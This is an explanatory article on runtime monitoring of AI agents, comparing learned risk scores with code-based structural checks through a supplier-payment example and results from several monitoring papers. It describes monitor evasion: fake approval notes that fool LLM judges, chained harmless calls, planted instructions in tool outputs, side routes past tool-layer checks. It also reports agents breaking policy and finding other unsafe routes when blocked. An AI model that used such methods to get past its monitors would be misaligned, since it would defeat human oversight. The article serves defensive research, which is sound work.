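# Learned risk scores and explicit structural checks in the runtime monitoring of AI agents

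## What is runtime monitoring of an AI agent, and in what two ways can a monitor judge an action?

Runtime monitoring of an AI agent means inspecting the agent's actions while it works and intervening when one looks wrong. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions that read files, query databases, send messages or move money. The monitor is a separate component that examines these actions and decides whether to allow an action, block it, ask a person to confirm it, or ask the agent for a revised plan. It can judge an action in two ways, with a learned risk score or with a structural check. A learned risk score is a number from a trained model that estimates how likely the action is to be unsafe. A structural check is a condition that ordinary code evaluates on named fields and stored state, such as "today's total plus this payment stays under the limit".

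### The agent loop and the gate

An agent works in a loop. A person makes a request, and the model responds with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The software around the model executes the call and returns the result. The model reads the result and proposes another call, repeating this until it reports that the task is complete. The trajectory is the record of actions and results so far. Some agents also write a plan, an ordered list of tool calls, before any call runs.

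A gate is a monitor that sits between the proposal of a tool call and its execution. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes its work as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. The gate holds the call, works out what state the system would be in if the call ran, and tests that projected state against the policy. If the test fails, the gate discards the projected state and sends feedback to the agent, which can then try something else. If it passes, the tool runs and the projected state becomes the stored one. *Soteria* (2026) splits the cycle into two operations. Before execution, its monitor adds the proposed call to the record as a tentative step without a result and tests the safety rules. After execution, it adds the completed step and retests any rule that depended on the result. The second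 operation matters because a gate that never records a payment will have the wrong total when it checks the next one.

A monitor can also check an action after it happens, which may be good enough if someone can undo the action, but not for a bank transfer or a sent email. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists unauthorized financial transactions and misconfigured deployments among the irreversible effects that an agent's plan can have. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor that lets the agent continue while holding the effects of its actions in a staging area, then decides whether to release them just before they would leave the machine. The monitor must report any refusal to the agent, which would otherwise continue as though the held payment had gone out.

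Blocking an unsafe action does not always make an agent behave safely. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report one experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. They stress that this result comes from a single study.

The arrangement is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson required that the mechanism resist tampering, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. A one-line spending check easily meets the last requirement, unlike a language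 model with billions of parameters. In 2000 Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies such a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. As Basin and colleagues (2012) restate his answer, it can enforce roughly those policies for which compliance depends only on the sequence of actions, and for which a compliant run has complied at every point along the way. Schneider's standard example forbids sending messages after reading a file. A two-state machine can enforce this rule. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on rejects any send. A daily spending cap can be enforced the same way, with a running total in place of the two states.

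### One payment, two kinds of judgment

Suppose a small company lets an AI assistant pay its suppliers up to 200 dollars a day in total. One day, after the assistant has spent 150 dollars, a manager types "pay the usual supplier". The assistant looks through past payments and proposes a call to the payment tool that would send 80 dollars to Harlow Paper.

A structural check for the cap reads the amount from the call and the day's total from storage. It adds 150 and 80, finds that 230 exceeds the cap of 200, and returns a failure with a reason. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), for example, are small Python functions that read a call's arguments and the state of a database. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a rule similar to the supplier rule, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, and writes the condition as *spent* + *v* ≤ *c*, where *v* is the new transfer and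 *c* is the cap. The monitor keeps one counter for each recipient and day.

A learned monitor takes some representation of the action and returns a number between 0 and 1. The representation varies considerably between monitors. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to nine features of a plan, including its length, its estimated cost and whether any step is irreversible. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to rate another model's actions, instead takes the text of the call and perhaps of the request and some of the trajectory. Suppose a learned monitor gives the Harlow payment a score of 0.15, an invented figure, because a modest payment to a known supplier resembles many harmless ones. Whoever set up the monitor also chose a threshold, the score above which it intervenes. With a threshold of 0.5, the payment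 goes through and the assistant breaks the cap. A model that had the running total among its inputs might well score the payment higher, but this isn't guaranteed, whereas the structural check will always fail the payment if its two inputs are right.

If the amount were 40 dollars instead, the total would be 190 and the cap check would pass. However, the payment records list two suppliers that the company pays every month. The manager's request is a case of under-specified intent because it doesn't specify the recipient or the amount, which the action needs. The cap check can't detect this because nobody wrote a condition for it. An LLM judge that reads the request alongside the payment history might detect that two suppliers fit. A second structural check that requires the request to name the recipient might also catch the problem, but it would interrupt many payments that everyone involved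 understood.

*Kairos* states that a monitor often cannot specify the user's intent in advance, so one that can only allow or refuse an action has to err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. This is a good reason to have more than two interventions. Hossain and colleagues' monitor has the four listed at the start, and for the ambiguous payment the obvious choice is to ask the manager.

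Code cannot check some conditions. Besides the transfer cap, Ray considers a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Code can compare the recipient with a list, but whether the body contains personal information depends on what the text means, and Ray assumes that only a fallible judge is available for that check.

### One call, a plan or a trajectory

Both methods can judge a single call, a plan or a trajectory, and the choice changes what they can catch. If the assistant proposes three 80-dollar payments and the limit is 200 dollars, a check on each call passes all three. A check on the plan adds them up to 240 dollars and fails the plan before any money moves. A plan with only two of the payments totals 160 dollars and passes, unless the monitor also counts the 150 dollars spent that morning, which is recorded in the trajectory.

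According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defenses that ship with agents mostly apply rules to individual tool calls. It reports that the attacks in STAC, a benchmark of multi-step attacks, succeed more than 90% of the time by chaining calls that are each harmless. The same problem can arise without an attacker. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the bank Barclays, describes an agent that does market research, consults a client, assesses the risk and executes a trade. Each step may look compliant, but the sequence breaks a rule that someone independent must approve the trade between analysis and execution. The paper's monitor tracks such rules with a state machine. In its bank-transfer example, a transfer call puts the machine into a "pending approval" state, and a manager must approve the transfer within 60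 seconds. To block unapproved transfers, the monitor would have to hold the money while waiting for approval. Otherwise, it would raise the alarm after the money had left.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much memory matters, using 120 multi-turn sessions that they wrote themselves. When their monitor judged each turn alone, it caught none of the 95 unsafe turns. When it also tracked exposed data, permissions, repeated unsafe attempts and cumulative cost, it caught all 95 and interrupted none of the 25 legitimate sessions, with no added learned component. Because the monitor's designers wrote the sessions, the perfect score is weak evidence of how often the monitor would work on real traffic, which they have not tested. The test is better evidence that the monitor fails without memory, since it then lacks the information from earlier turns that it needs to recognize the unsafe ones.

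### Misses, false blocks and thresholds

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a violation it lets through, and a false block, or false positive, is a permitted action it stops or interrupts. The table uses counts from a 200-case stress test that Hossain and colleagues wrote to avoid the vocabulary of their own rules. It reduces their four interventions to two columns.

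| Correct response, by the benchmark's labels | Monitor allowed it | Monitor intervened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 19 | 16 (false blocks) | 35 |
| Block, confirm or revise | 23 (misses) | 142 | 165 |

The monitor's operating point consists of its miss rate, 23 out of 165 (about 14%), and its false-block rate, 16 out of 35 (about 46%). The errors in each category varied in severity. Of the 16 false blocks, 13 were only requests for confirmation. Of the 23 misses, 15 were plans that needed revision and six were plans that the monitor should have blocked outright. The counts are better as an illustration than as a measure of performance because they do not quite agree with the rest of the paper. By these counts, the monitor chose the right one of four interventions in 48.5% of cases, but the paper reports 43.5%.

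Solko-Breslin and colleagues note that a high threshold risks letting harmful actions through, while a low one risks blocking safe actions. A threshold of 0.1 would catch the 80-dollar payment, which scored 0.15, but probably also a large share of the company's ordinary payments. Calibration adjusts scores so that, for example, about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are in fact unsafe. This makes thresholds easier to interpret but does not remove the trade-off. A bare structural check also makes mistakes, but it has no threshold to adjust, so correcting them means changing the rule or its inputs.

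A gate that stops attacks can also keep the agent from completing its tasks. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes of AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that the agent reads. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A gate built on one small judge model cut that to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A gate built on another judge intervened on 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24%, but 30 attacks succeeded, a drop that was not statistically significant. Because the judges differ, these results don't show how one judge would perform at two thresholds. They do show why a low count of successful attacks means little without the share of calls that the gate stopped.

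### Written rules and given fields

An LLM judge is a learned monitor even when its prompt contains the rule. With "no more than 200 dollars a day" in the prompt, the verdict still comes from a trained model, which has to find the earlier payments in the text, add them correctly, and not let other text change its answer. Added text can change a judge's verdict, whereas a line of code that compares 230 with 200 gives the same answer regardless. Ray took 35 violating instructions from AgentDojo and added a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested. The test items were bare instructions without the context of a real tool call, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

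A check run by code can still give the wrong result if its inputs are wrong or incomplete. The supplier cap depends on the amount, the stored total and the date, so if the payment tool logs euros as dollars, the check will calculate correctly from the wrong amounts. Schneider's analysis required the input to an enforcement mechanism to be both correct and complete. For the rule against sending messages after reading a file, he pointed out that there might be many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. An assistant that can run shell commands could perhaps pay a supplier through the bank's web interface, and a check attached to the payment tool would not detect that payment. Because a monitor at the tool layer receives only the actions that the agent declares, *Kairos* places its monitor at the machine's input and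 output. In the design of Wang and colleagues, a monitor can also miss a violation if an event arrives too late.

Some of the fields that rules check are guesses. To run their monitor on R-Judge, a public benchmark of agent records, Hossain and colleagues had to infer information about each tool from tables of keywords, so the exact rules ran on approximate inputs. Sometimes a field is the output of another learned model. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of a formal rule that blocks a call to an outside service if the call depends on any message containing confidential company information. A classifier puts the probability that a message is confidential at 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for another. Both are below a cut-off of 0.5, so each message is marked as not confidential and the rule allows the call. Yet the probability that at least one of them is confidential is about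 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

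## How does a learned risk score work, and what can it not see?

Learned scorers differ mostly in which description of the action they receive. A classifier on hand-made features receives a short row of numbers. An LLM judge receives text, as does a guard model, which has been trained further to sort safe content from unsafe. An activation readout receives numbers from inside the agent's model while the agent decides what to do. Anything missing from the description cannot affect the score, however good the scorer is.

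### A classifier on nine features

The scorer in Hossain and colleagues' monitor is small enough to follow in full. Code computes the nine features from annotations on each step of the agent's plan. Suppose the plan for the Harlow Paper payment has three steps: read the invoice from a file, look up the supplier's bank details in a database, and send 80 dollars through the bank's network service.

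| Feature | Value for the Harlow plan |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 3 |
| Any irreversible step (1 = yes) | 1 |
| File steps | 1 |
| Database steps | 1 |
| Network steps | 1 |
| Any sensitive step (1 = yes) | 1 |
| Total estimated cost | 80 |
| Number of different tool categories | 3 |
| Any step that deletes something (1 = yes) | 0 |

The code then rescales each feature by subtracting its average over the training plans and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts costs and yes-or-no flags on comparable scales. Logistic regression multiplies each rescaled feature by a weight and adds the products, plus a constant, to get a total *z*. The score is

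score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a *z* of 2 gives 0.88 and a *z* of −2 gives 0.12. Training finds the weights that make the training labels as probable as possible. Because the model only adds up weighted features, it can't learn that cost matters more when a step is irreversible unless someone supplies a feature for that combination.

Hossain and colleagues generated almost all of their 428 plans from templates and labeled the plans "safe" or "unsafe" themselves. They used 240 plans to fit the weights, 60 to calibrate the scores and 128 to test them. They also describe a 63-plan validation set for choosing thresholds, which must overlap with at least one of the other three sets because those already add up to 428.

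The scorer takes very little compute. The whole monitor, including its rules, takes a median of 0.205 milliseconds per plan on one processor core, and the regression accounts for most of that time.

### What calibration changes

The raw output of a logistic regression looks like a probability, but it may not match how often such plans are actually unsafe. The settings of the released scorer suggest one reason. About four in five of the test plans are unsafe (103 of 128), but the fitting procedure gives the safe and unsafe classes equal total weight, as though half were. Platt scaling corrects this sort of mismatch with a second, smaller logistic regression. It takes the raw score *s* and returns

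calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*))),

where *a* and *b* are the two numbers that best fit a separate set of labelled cases, here the 60 calibration plans. If plans with raw scores near 0.6 turned out to be unsafe 75% of the time, the fit would push 0.6 up towards 0.75.

Expected calibration error measures how far the scores differ from the actual share of unsafe plans. Hossain and colleagues sorted the 128 test plans by score into 15 bins of equal width. The gap in each bin is the difference between the average score and the share of plans that are unsafe. For example, a bin with an average score of 0.70 and 60% unsafe plans has a gap of 0.10. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of plans in each bin. Platt scaling reduced it from 0.085 to 0.013.

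With 128 plans in 15 bins, the average bin holds fewer than nine plans, and relabelling one plan in a bin of eight would move that bin's unsafe share by 12.5 percentage points. The improvement over the raw scores is plausible, but smaller differences in error mean little. Hossain and colleagues write that Platt scaling gave the lowest error, but their table lists 0.012 for isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve. They also give a better reason for preferring Platt scaling, which is that isotonic regression can easily overfit 60 cases.

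Calibration also depends on how common unsafe plans are. In the benchmark, 80% of plans are unsafe, and the scores reflect that share. Suppose that only 1% of plans in a real office are unsafe, but that the safe and unsafe plans otherwise resemble those in the benchmark. By Bayes' rule, a plan with a calibrated score of 0.7 from this scorer would then have about a 0.6% chance of being unsafe, rather than 70%. An operator would need to recalibrate the scorer on local cases before treating its scores as probabilities.

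Platt scaling also preserves the order of the scores if *a* is positive. An operator can use it to interpret a score of 0.38, but two plans that both received 0.38 will still have the same score after scaling.

### LLM judges and guard models

An LLM judge needs no feature list and often no training for the task, because a prompt replaces labelled examples. Ray used the same short prompt to have every score-producing judge rate, as a whole number from 0 to 100, how likely an action is to violate "a safety, security, privacy, authorization, or financial-control policy". A program then divides the first whole number in that range in the reply by 100.

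If the judge refuses to answer or gives an unreadable reply, the program records a score of 0.5. Whether this default blocks the call depends on the gate's threshold. Ray's gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked calls that scored 0.5 or more, so the default would block the call. His gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked at 0.7, so the same default would let the call through.

Ray compared 23 judges, including one guard model, on 132 AgentDojo instructions, 97 from users and 35 from attackers. It measured each judge by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacker instruction scores higher than a randomly chosen user instruction, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Larger models did not reliably do better. With only 35 attacker instructions, most of the differences between judges were too small to establish.

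A judge is slow because it runs a large model over the text. In the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took about 1,200 milliseconds per plan. That delay may be acceptable before a bank transfer, but an agent that makes hundreds of small calls would wait minutes in total.

Guard models learn from labelled examples, so what they can detect depends heavily on the categories used for labelling. Llama-Guard-3-8B, Meta's content-safety classifier, uses a taxonomy of harmful content. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" instead of a graded score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. This short output takes little time to generate, but the 8-billion-parameter model must still process the whole input.

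Ray tested it on a curated set of 60 tool calls, where it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted calls. On the AgentDojo instructions it flagged only 54% of the violations, with a similar false-block rate of 10%. Ray attributes the drop to the taxonomy, which only partly covers agent policies. For example, the monitor may need to stop a request to send money to a new account even though the request contains nothing hateful or violent.

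### Reading the agent's activations

Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A readout, or probe, is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and usually computes a weighted sum, much like the plan scorer above. The operator needs access to the model's internals to use a probe, so it won't work for most agents that run on a commercial model through an ordinary programming interface.

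In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of Barclays trained readouts to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. They used two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and a public NVIDIA dataset of multi-step tool use. On calls held out from training, the readouts chose the right level 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. Most calls in the data are low risk, so labelling every call "low" would have scored nearly as well, at 88.8% and 86.7%. Overall accuracy is therefore less informative than how well the readouts detected high-risk calls. They caught 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, while marking only 2–3% of the other calls as high risk.

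These scores are learned from labels that Tatsat and Shater assigned using groups of keywords, with authentication, outbound messages and dangerous commands in the high-risk tier. A readout trained on such labels predicts what type of action is coming, but is little help in determining whether anyone authorized it. Most of Gemma's strongest risk features concern passwords and logins, as expected from the keywords. One of GPT-OSS's strongest features is about "motivation / overcoming challenges", which is harder to connect with risk.

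Tatsat and Shater obtained these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Readouts on the original activations predicted better on the held-back data, but they kept the sparse features because an auditor can inspect them. Their risk readout carried over less well to a second benchmark than their readout that predicts whether the agent needs a tool.

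In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) wrote 24 task templates with simulated tools, each in two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket. The same critical action is unauthorized in one version and permitted in the other. The safe training examples included the permitted versions, so the readout could not succeed merely by recognizing the type of action. They set the threshold to flag 10% of the permitted critical actions in their development data. On new tasks with four open models, the readout, taken just before the agent wrote the call, flagged 84–98% of violations and 7–14% of permitted critical actions.

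At that moment, monitors that read text did about as well as the readout. AUC, measured within each model and template, was 0.941 for the readout, 0.944 for a language model that read the agent's history and reasoning, and 0.934 for a simple classifier on weighted word counts. On only the violations and their permitted twins, both text monitors did better than the readout, probably because the text stated the permission.

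The readout's clearest advantage is its speed. The weighted sum takes 9 to 19 microseconds on a processor because the agent has already computed the activations. The complete gate takes 32 to 97 milliseconds per call, compared with 33 seconds for the language model, which processes about 4,000 tokens for each action.

This makes it practical to check every action, and Fayyazi and colleagues found that checking only one was not enough. When their gate flagged an action, it made the agent rewrite its turn while adding a fixed pattern to the agent's activations to steer it away from the violation. When the gate intervened at only one turn in tests with Gemma-4, 70% of the violations it prevented happened within the next six turns anyway. Checking every action cut the share of unauthorized tasks that ended in a violation from 68% to 15% for Gemma-4, but only from 77% to 63% for GPT-OSS. Repeated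 false alarms also reduced the share of authorized tasks that Gemma-4 completed from 100% to 94%. These results measure the readout and the steering together, so they don't show how well blocking flagged actions without steering would work. Fayyazi and colleagues did not test agents trained to hide their intentions from the readout.

### Identical inputs get identical scores

Consider a simplified plan scorer with invented weights:

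*z* = −3 + 2 × (irreversible) + 1.5 × (sensitive) + 0.01 × (cost).

A plan with no irreversible or sensitive step and a cost of 250 has *z* = −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38. The plan is within budget if 300 remains and over budget by 50 if 200 remains, but its score is 0.38 in both cases. With a threshold of 0.5 the monitor allows the plan in both cases, and with a threshold of 0.3 it intervenes in both.

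No threshold can separate an over-budget plan from a permitted one when the monitor receives the same description of both. Let *p* be the probability that the monitor intervenes on a plan with that description. With a fixed threshold, *p* is either 0 or 1, and if the monitor sometimes decides at random, *p* can be anything in between. Because *p* is the same for both plans, the miss rate for such plans is 1 − *p* and the false-block rate is *p*. These rates add up to 1, as they would for a monitor that ignored the plan altogether. More training data, a larger model or better calibration could change *p* but not this sum.

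The nine-feature scorer of Hossain and colleagues has the same gap. Each plan comes with a record of the remaining budget, but that number is not one of the features, and in their tests the score alone caught none of the over-budget plans. The gap comes from the choice of features, since a learned scorer could receive the remaining budget as an input.

With that input, logistic regression could learn a term such as 0.1 × (cost − remaining budget). For the plan above, the term would be −5 with 300 left and +5 with 200 left, which is enough to separate the cases. But other terms in the sum could outweigh it. If the full formula were *z* = 2 × (irreversible) + 0.1 × (cost − remaining budget), an irreversible plan that fits the budget with 10 to spare would have *z* = 2 − 1 = 1 and a score of 0.73. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would stop it. Such a scorer would make mistakes on plans close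 to the limit, though it would do well on plans far from it.

Ray states the general result for a single decision with fixed information. For any miss rate an operator accepts, there is a lowest achievable false-block rate, and no model, combination of models or wrapper around them can go below it without more information. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result about the best test between two hypotheses. Adding information can never make the best possible rule worse, and may make it better. A particular judge with a particular prompt has no such guarantee, because it may ignore the new information or use it badly.

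Fayyazi and colleagues' paired tasks show the limit. The two versions of a task are identical until the agent reads the fact that distinguishes them. Before that point, every monitor they tried performed at chance, with AUC between 0.48 and 0.51. Immediately after the agent had read the fact, the readout reached only 0.58, which suggests that having the fact in the input is not enough to reliably predict what the agent will do about it.

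### Whether judges use the context they receive

Ray tested whether judges notice who gave an instruction. He took the final call from each of 123 AgentDojo tasks and made two versions of each case, with byte-identical calls, arguments and accompanying text. The instruction to make the call came from the user in the authorized version and from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it, in the unauthorized version. A judge that saw only the call would have to score both versions the same. Ray's judges also saw the source of the instruction, and he tested whether they would score the unauthorized version higher.

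| Judge size (parameters) | Unauthorized version scored higher | Tied | Authorized version scored higher | Share with ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 56.1% |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 96.7% |

Despite its 56.1% result, the 3-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorized version higher in only 15 of 123 pairs (12%) and gave both versions the same score in almost all the others. The information in its prompt rarely changed its answer, while the 7-billion-parameter judge used that information almost every time.

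Ray constructed the test pairs under the policy that only the user can authorize an action, which makes the labels exact but the cases artificial. The percentages are not detection rates, because the unauthorized version can score higher without crossing the threshold. All three judges are very small by the standards of 2026, and a current large model might well do better. The test does show that an operator cannot assume a judge uses a fact just because it appears in the prompt. An operator can easily check by changing that fact and holding everything else fixed, and the same method would work for a remaining budget or an expired permission.

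Activation readouts can fail in a different way, because they depend on the agent's understanding of the situation. Some attacks in AgentDojo carry the user's name, and agents mistake them for real requests. Fayyazi and colleagues had trained a readout on their own tasks, and it did not flag these attacks. They explain that it detects actions the agent believes to be unauthorized, and here the agent believed it had permission. After they recalibrated the readout on 29 AgentDojo tasks, their gate reduced the rate of successful attacks on 68 other tasks from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for GPT-OSS. The activations evidently contained some sign of the attack that the original readout had not learned to use.

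### Scores that rank cases for review

A score can also be useful without a threshold. A security team that has time to look at one call in ten needs the most dangerous calls ranked first, whether the top score is 0.9 or 0.4. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scorer designed for this purpose, which rates an agent's calls to "skills", tools that a user can install.

One part of the score depends only on the skill, including its permissions and where it came from. The other part depends on the particular call and combines five signals: risky intent in the request, sensitive arguments, the trustworthiness of earlier tool outputs, the history of the run, and whether untrusted content flows into a risky action such as running code. The scorer is a formula with set weights, so it is somewhere between a trained classifier and a collection of rules. Zhang and colleagues tuned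 the balance between the two parts on validation data.

They tested it on a benchmark of 3,000 calls that they built themselves. Of these, 450 contain planted instructions, as in AgentDojo. The training data contains no attacks of this type. Of the 450 calls, 164 counted as high risk. A reviewer who checked only the 45 with the highest scores would find 25 high-risk calls, compared with about 16 in a random selection of 45, and would miss the other 139.

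Zhang and colleagues' main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the share of high-risk calls among those reviewed so far, averaged as the reviewer moves down the list. The learned score reached 0.439, compared with 0.364 for giving every call the same score. On 450 calls of more familiar types, the gain was smaller, from 0.169 to 0.204.

Context also produced only a modest gain. A version of the scorer that used only the request reached 0.399 on the unfamiliar attacks, and adding the run's history and the sources of its content raised this to 0.405. Combining the scorer's output with the rating of the skill itself raised the result further, to 0.439.

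Zhang and colleagues also partly constructed the benchmark's risk targets themselves. They combined a label for the correct action, weighted 65%, with a formula based on factors such as the attack type and the skill's permissions. Since the scorer also uses permissions, the formula could in principle have favored it. When they repeated the evaluation with the action labels alone, the ranking results hardly changed.

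A score can be well calibrated but rank calls poorly, or the reverse. For example, a scorer that gave every call the same score, equal to the overall share of high-risk calls, would be perfectly calibrated on average but useless for deciding which call to inspect. On the familiar calls, the rating based only on the skill had the lowest calibration error of all the methods, 0.149, but ranked the calls barely better than chance. The combined score ranked them best but had a calibration error of 0.277.

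Zhang and colleagues also used the score to decide which calls to block. They selected two policies that ranked the calls equally well but set different thresholds. On the unfamiliar attacks, the more lenient policy blocked no permitted calls but missed 84% of the malicious ones. The stricter policy missed 48% but blocked 34% of permitted calls. Neither would be acceptable for a payment assistant, although the ranking could help a reviewer decide which calls to look at first.

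## How does an explicit check work, and which rules can it enforce?

An explicit check has three parts: an event that triggers it, a condition that code tests when the event occurs, and a response if the condition holds. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) turns these parts into a small rule language for agents. In one example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. The user's son Bob often receives money, but the user might also know a colleague called Bob. The rule's trigger is a proposed transfer, its condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and its response is to ask the user.

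### Trigger, condition and response

In AgentSpec, a rule for the 200-dollar cap on supplier payments would look roughly like this:

```
rule @daily_supplier_cap
trigger
    send_payment
check
    over_daily_cap
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

`over_daily_cap` is a short Python function that someone has to write. It returns true if the payment would take the day's total over $200, as the $80 payment to Harlow Paper would, and the rule then fires. A rule can list several conditions and fires only if all of them are true. If no rule fires, the call goes ahead.

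AgentSpec can respond to a broken rule in four ways: stop the task, ask the user, run another action that the rule specifies, or tell the agent which rule it broke so that it can propose something else. Stopping would end the assistant's work over one payment that was too large. Asking the manager would turn the cap into a warning, since the manager could approve the payment anyway. The rule above uses the last response, which lets the assistant propose 50 dollars or wait until tomorrow.

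Testing the conditions takes 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents that Wang and colleagues tested with AgentSpec took 10 to 25 seconds per task. For a household robot agent, they wrote 12 rules to cover 250 hazardous instructions from an existing benchmark. One rule, which allows pouring only onto things that may get wet, prevents 96 of the hazards. With the rules, the agent carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Because they wrote the rules from the benchmark's own hazards, the result shows that AgentSpec's rule language can express such rules, but it is little evidence of protection against hazards that nobody has described.

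The results were less clear-cut for an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). Wang and colleagues report a figure above 90%, which is consistent with excluding two categories where the agent's code did not contain the fault in question. They reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

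### Rules about earlier calls

Many policies concern the order of actions. An AgentSpec condition can read the trajectory, so a programmer could write a function that searches it for an earlier login. But the language itself has no words for "before" or "after". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, a language that has them.

One Agent-C example comes from a public benchmark in which an agent works for an online shop. The shop's policy is to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. A customer asks to return a camera, and the agent opens her order without checking who she is. A guard model that was supposed to apply the written policy did not prevent this. The Agent-C rule requires that, before any call that reads an order's details, the record contain an earlier successful call that looked up the customer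 by email. The order must also exist and belong to the customer that the lookup returned. Without the ownership condition, a customer could confirm her own identity and then open somebody else's order.

Agent-C rules can also read stored data that never appeared in the conversation. The shop sends refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, tried to make the refund even though its prompt contained the policy. The Agent-C rule compares the proposed payment method with the one in the order record. With this rule, the agent refused and passed the customer to a human.

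When the agent runs on an open model, Agent-C checks each call as the model writes it and makes the model rewrite any part that would break a rule. With a commercial model, it has to reject the whole call and request another. Kamath and colleagues report that agents on open models followed the policies 38% of the time without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Any system that refuses every call its rules forbid will score 100% against those rules, so task success is more informative. With Agent-C, GPT-5's task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

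### Checking a plan before it runs

A gate that checks each call may catch a problem too late, after earlier actions have left the agent with no good way to finish. *Soteria* therefore also checks the whole plan. The agent writes its plan as a flowchart with branches, and an automated theorem prover checks every path through it before any tool runs.

For example, a plan to cancel an airline booking might look up the reservation, check whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and then either cancel or decline. The airline's policy also requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip. The prover finds a path that reaches the cancellation without this step, and the planner receives the failed rule and tries again. The prover also tests each tool's preconditions, such as a positive amount for a payment, and rules about where a value came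 from. A refund amount, for instance, must come from the reservation record, so the agent cannot make up a number. The system tests this by tracking which tool results contributed to each value.

Verifying the plan does not prevent every violation, because the agent can depart from a verified plan and some plans never pass verification. On 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, 74% of runs had no violations when the agent wrote an unverified plan, and 80% had none when the prover checked the plan. Adding the monitor that checks each call raised the share to 100%.

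*Soteria* reports no violations on 207 tasks from public benchmarks, each run with four models. No competing method exceeded 93% of tasks without a violation. The evaluation counts violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so, as with Agent-C, it can't show whether the formulas leave out a rule. The success rate, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, was 5 to 44 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

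With no guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of 43 long tasks involving files and documents, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With the verified plans and the monitor, it completed fewer tasks overall (18.6%), but all without violations. Planning also raised the average cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents.

### What a gate can enforce

All these systems enforce rules by refusing calls, and Ray proves what a gate of this type can and cannot achieve. He requires two things of the gate. It must never let a violation through, whatever the agent proposes, and it must never interfere with an agent that is following the rule. A gate can meet both requirements only for rules with two properties:

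- Every violation happens at a definite step, after which nothing the agent does could put it right.
- The gate's memory can distinguish histories that are still permitted from those that have already broken the rule.

A gate can enforce any rule with both properties by tracking the history and blocking exactly the actions that would complete a violation.

The first property is necessary because a gate cannot stop a violation that has no definite step at which the rule is broken. However much of such a run the gate has observed, the agent could still go on to comply. Blocking the next action might therefore interfere with a compliant agent, so the gate must allow each action and ends up allowing the entire violation. Ray shows that choosing at random does not help, and neither does replacing a bad action with a safer one, although a replacement may disrupt the user less than a block.

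The second property concerns memory. Suppose the company forbids paying the same invoice twice. A second payment is a definite violation, but a gate that stores only the last ten calls will miss it if the first payment was a month ago. To catch it, the gate can keep a small counter for every invoice number.

The theorem also depends on the gate having correct facts. If a rule depends on whether an email contains personal information, Ray assumes that something correctly tells the gate whether each email does. His three example policies for an assistant that sends email and money differ in how reasonable this assumption is.

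| Policy | When the gate blocks | What it stores | What it must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
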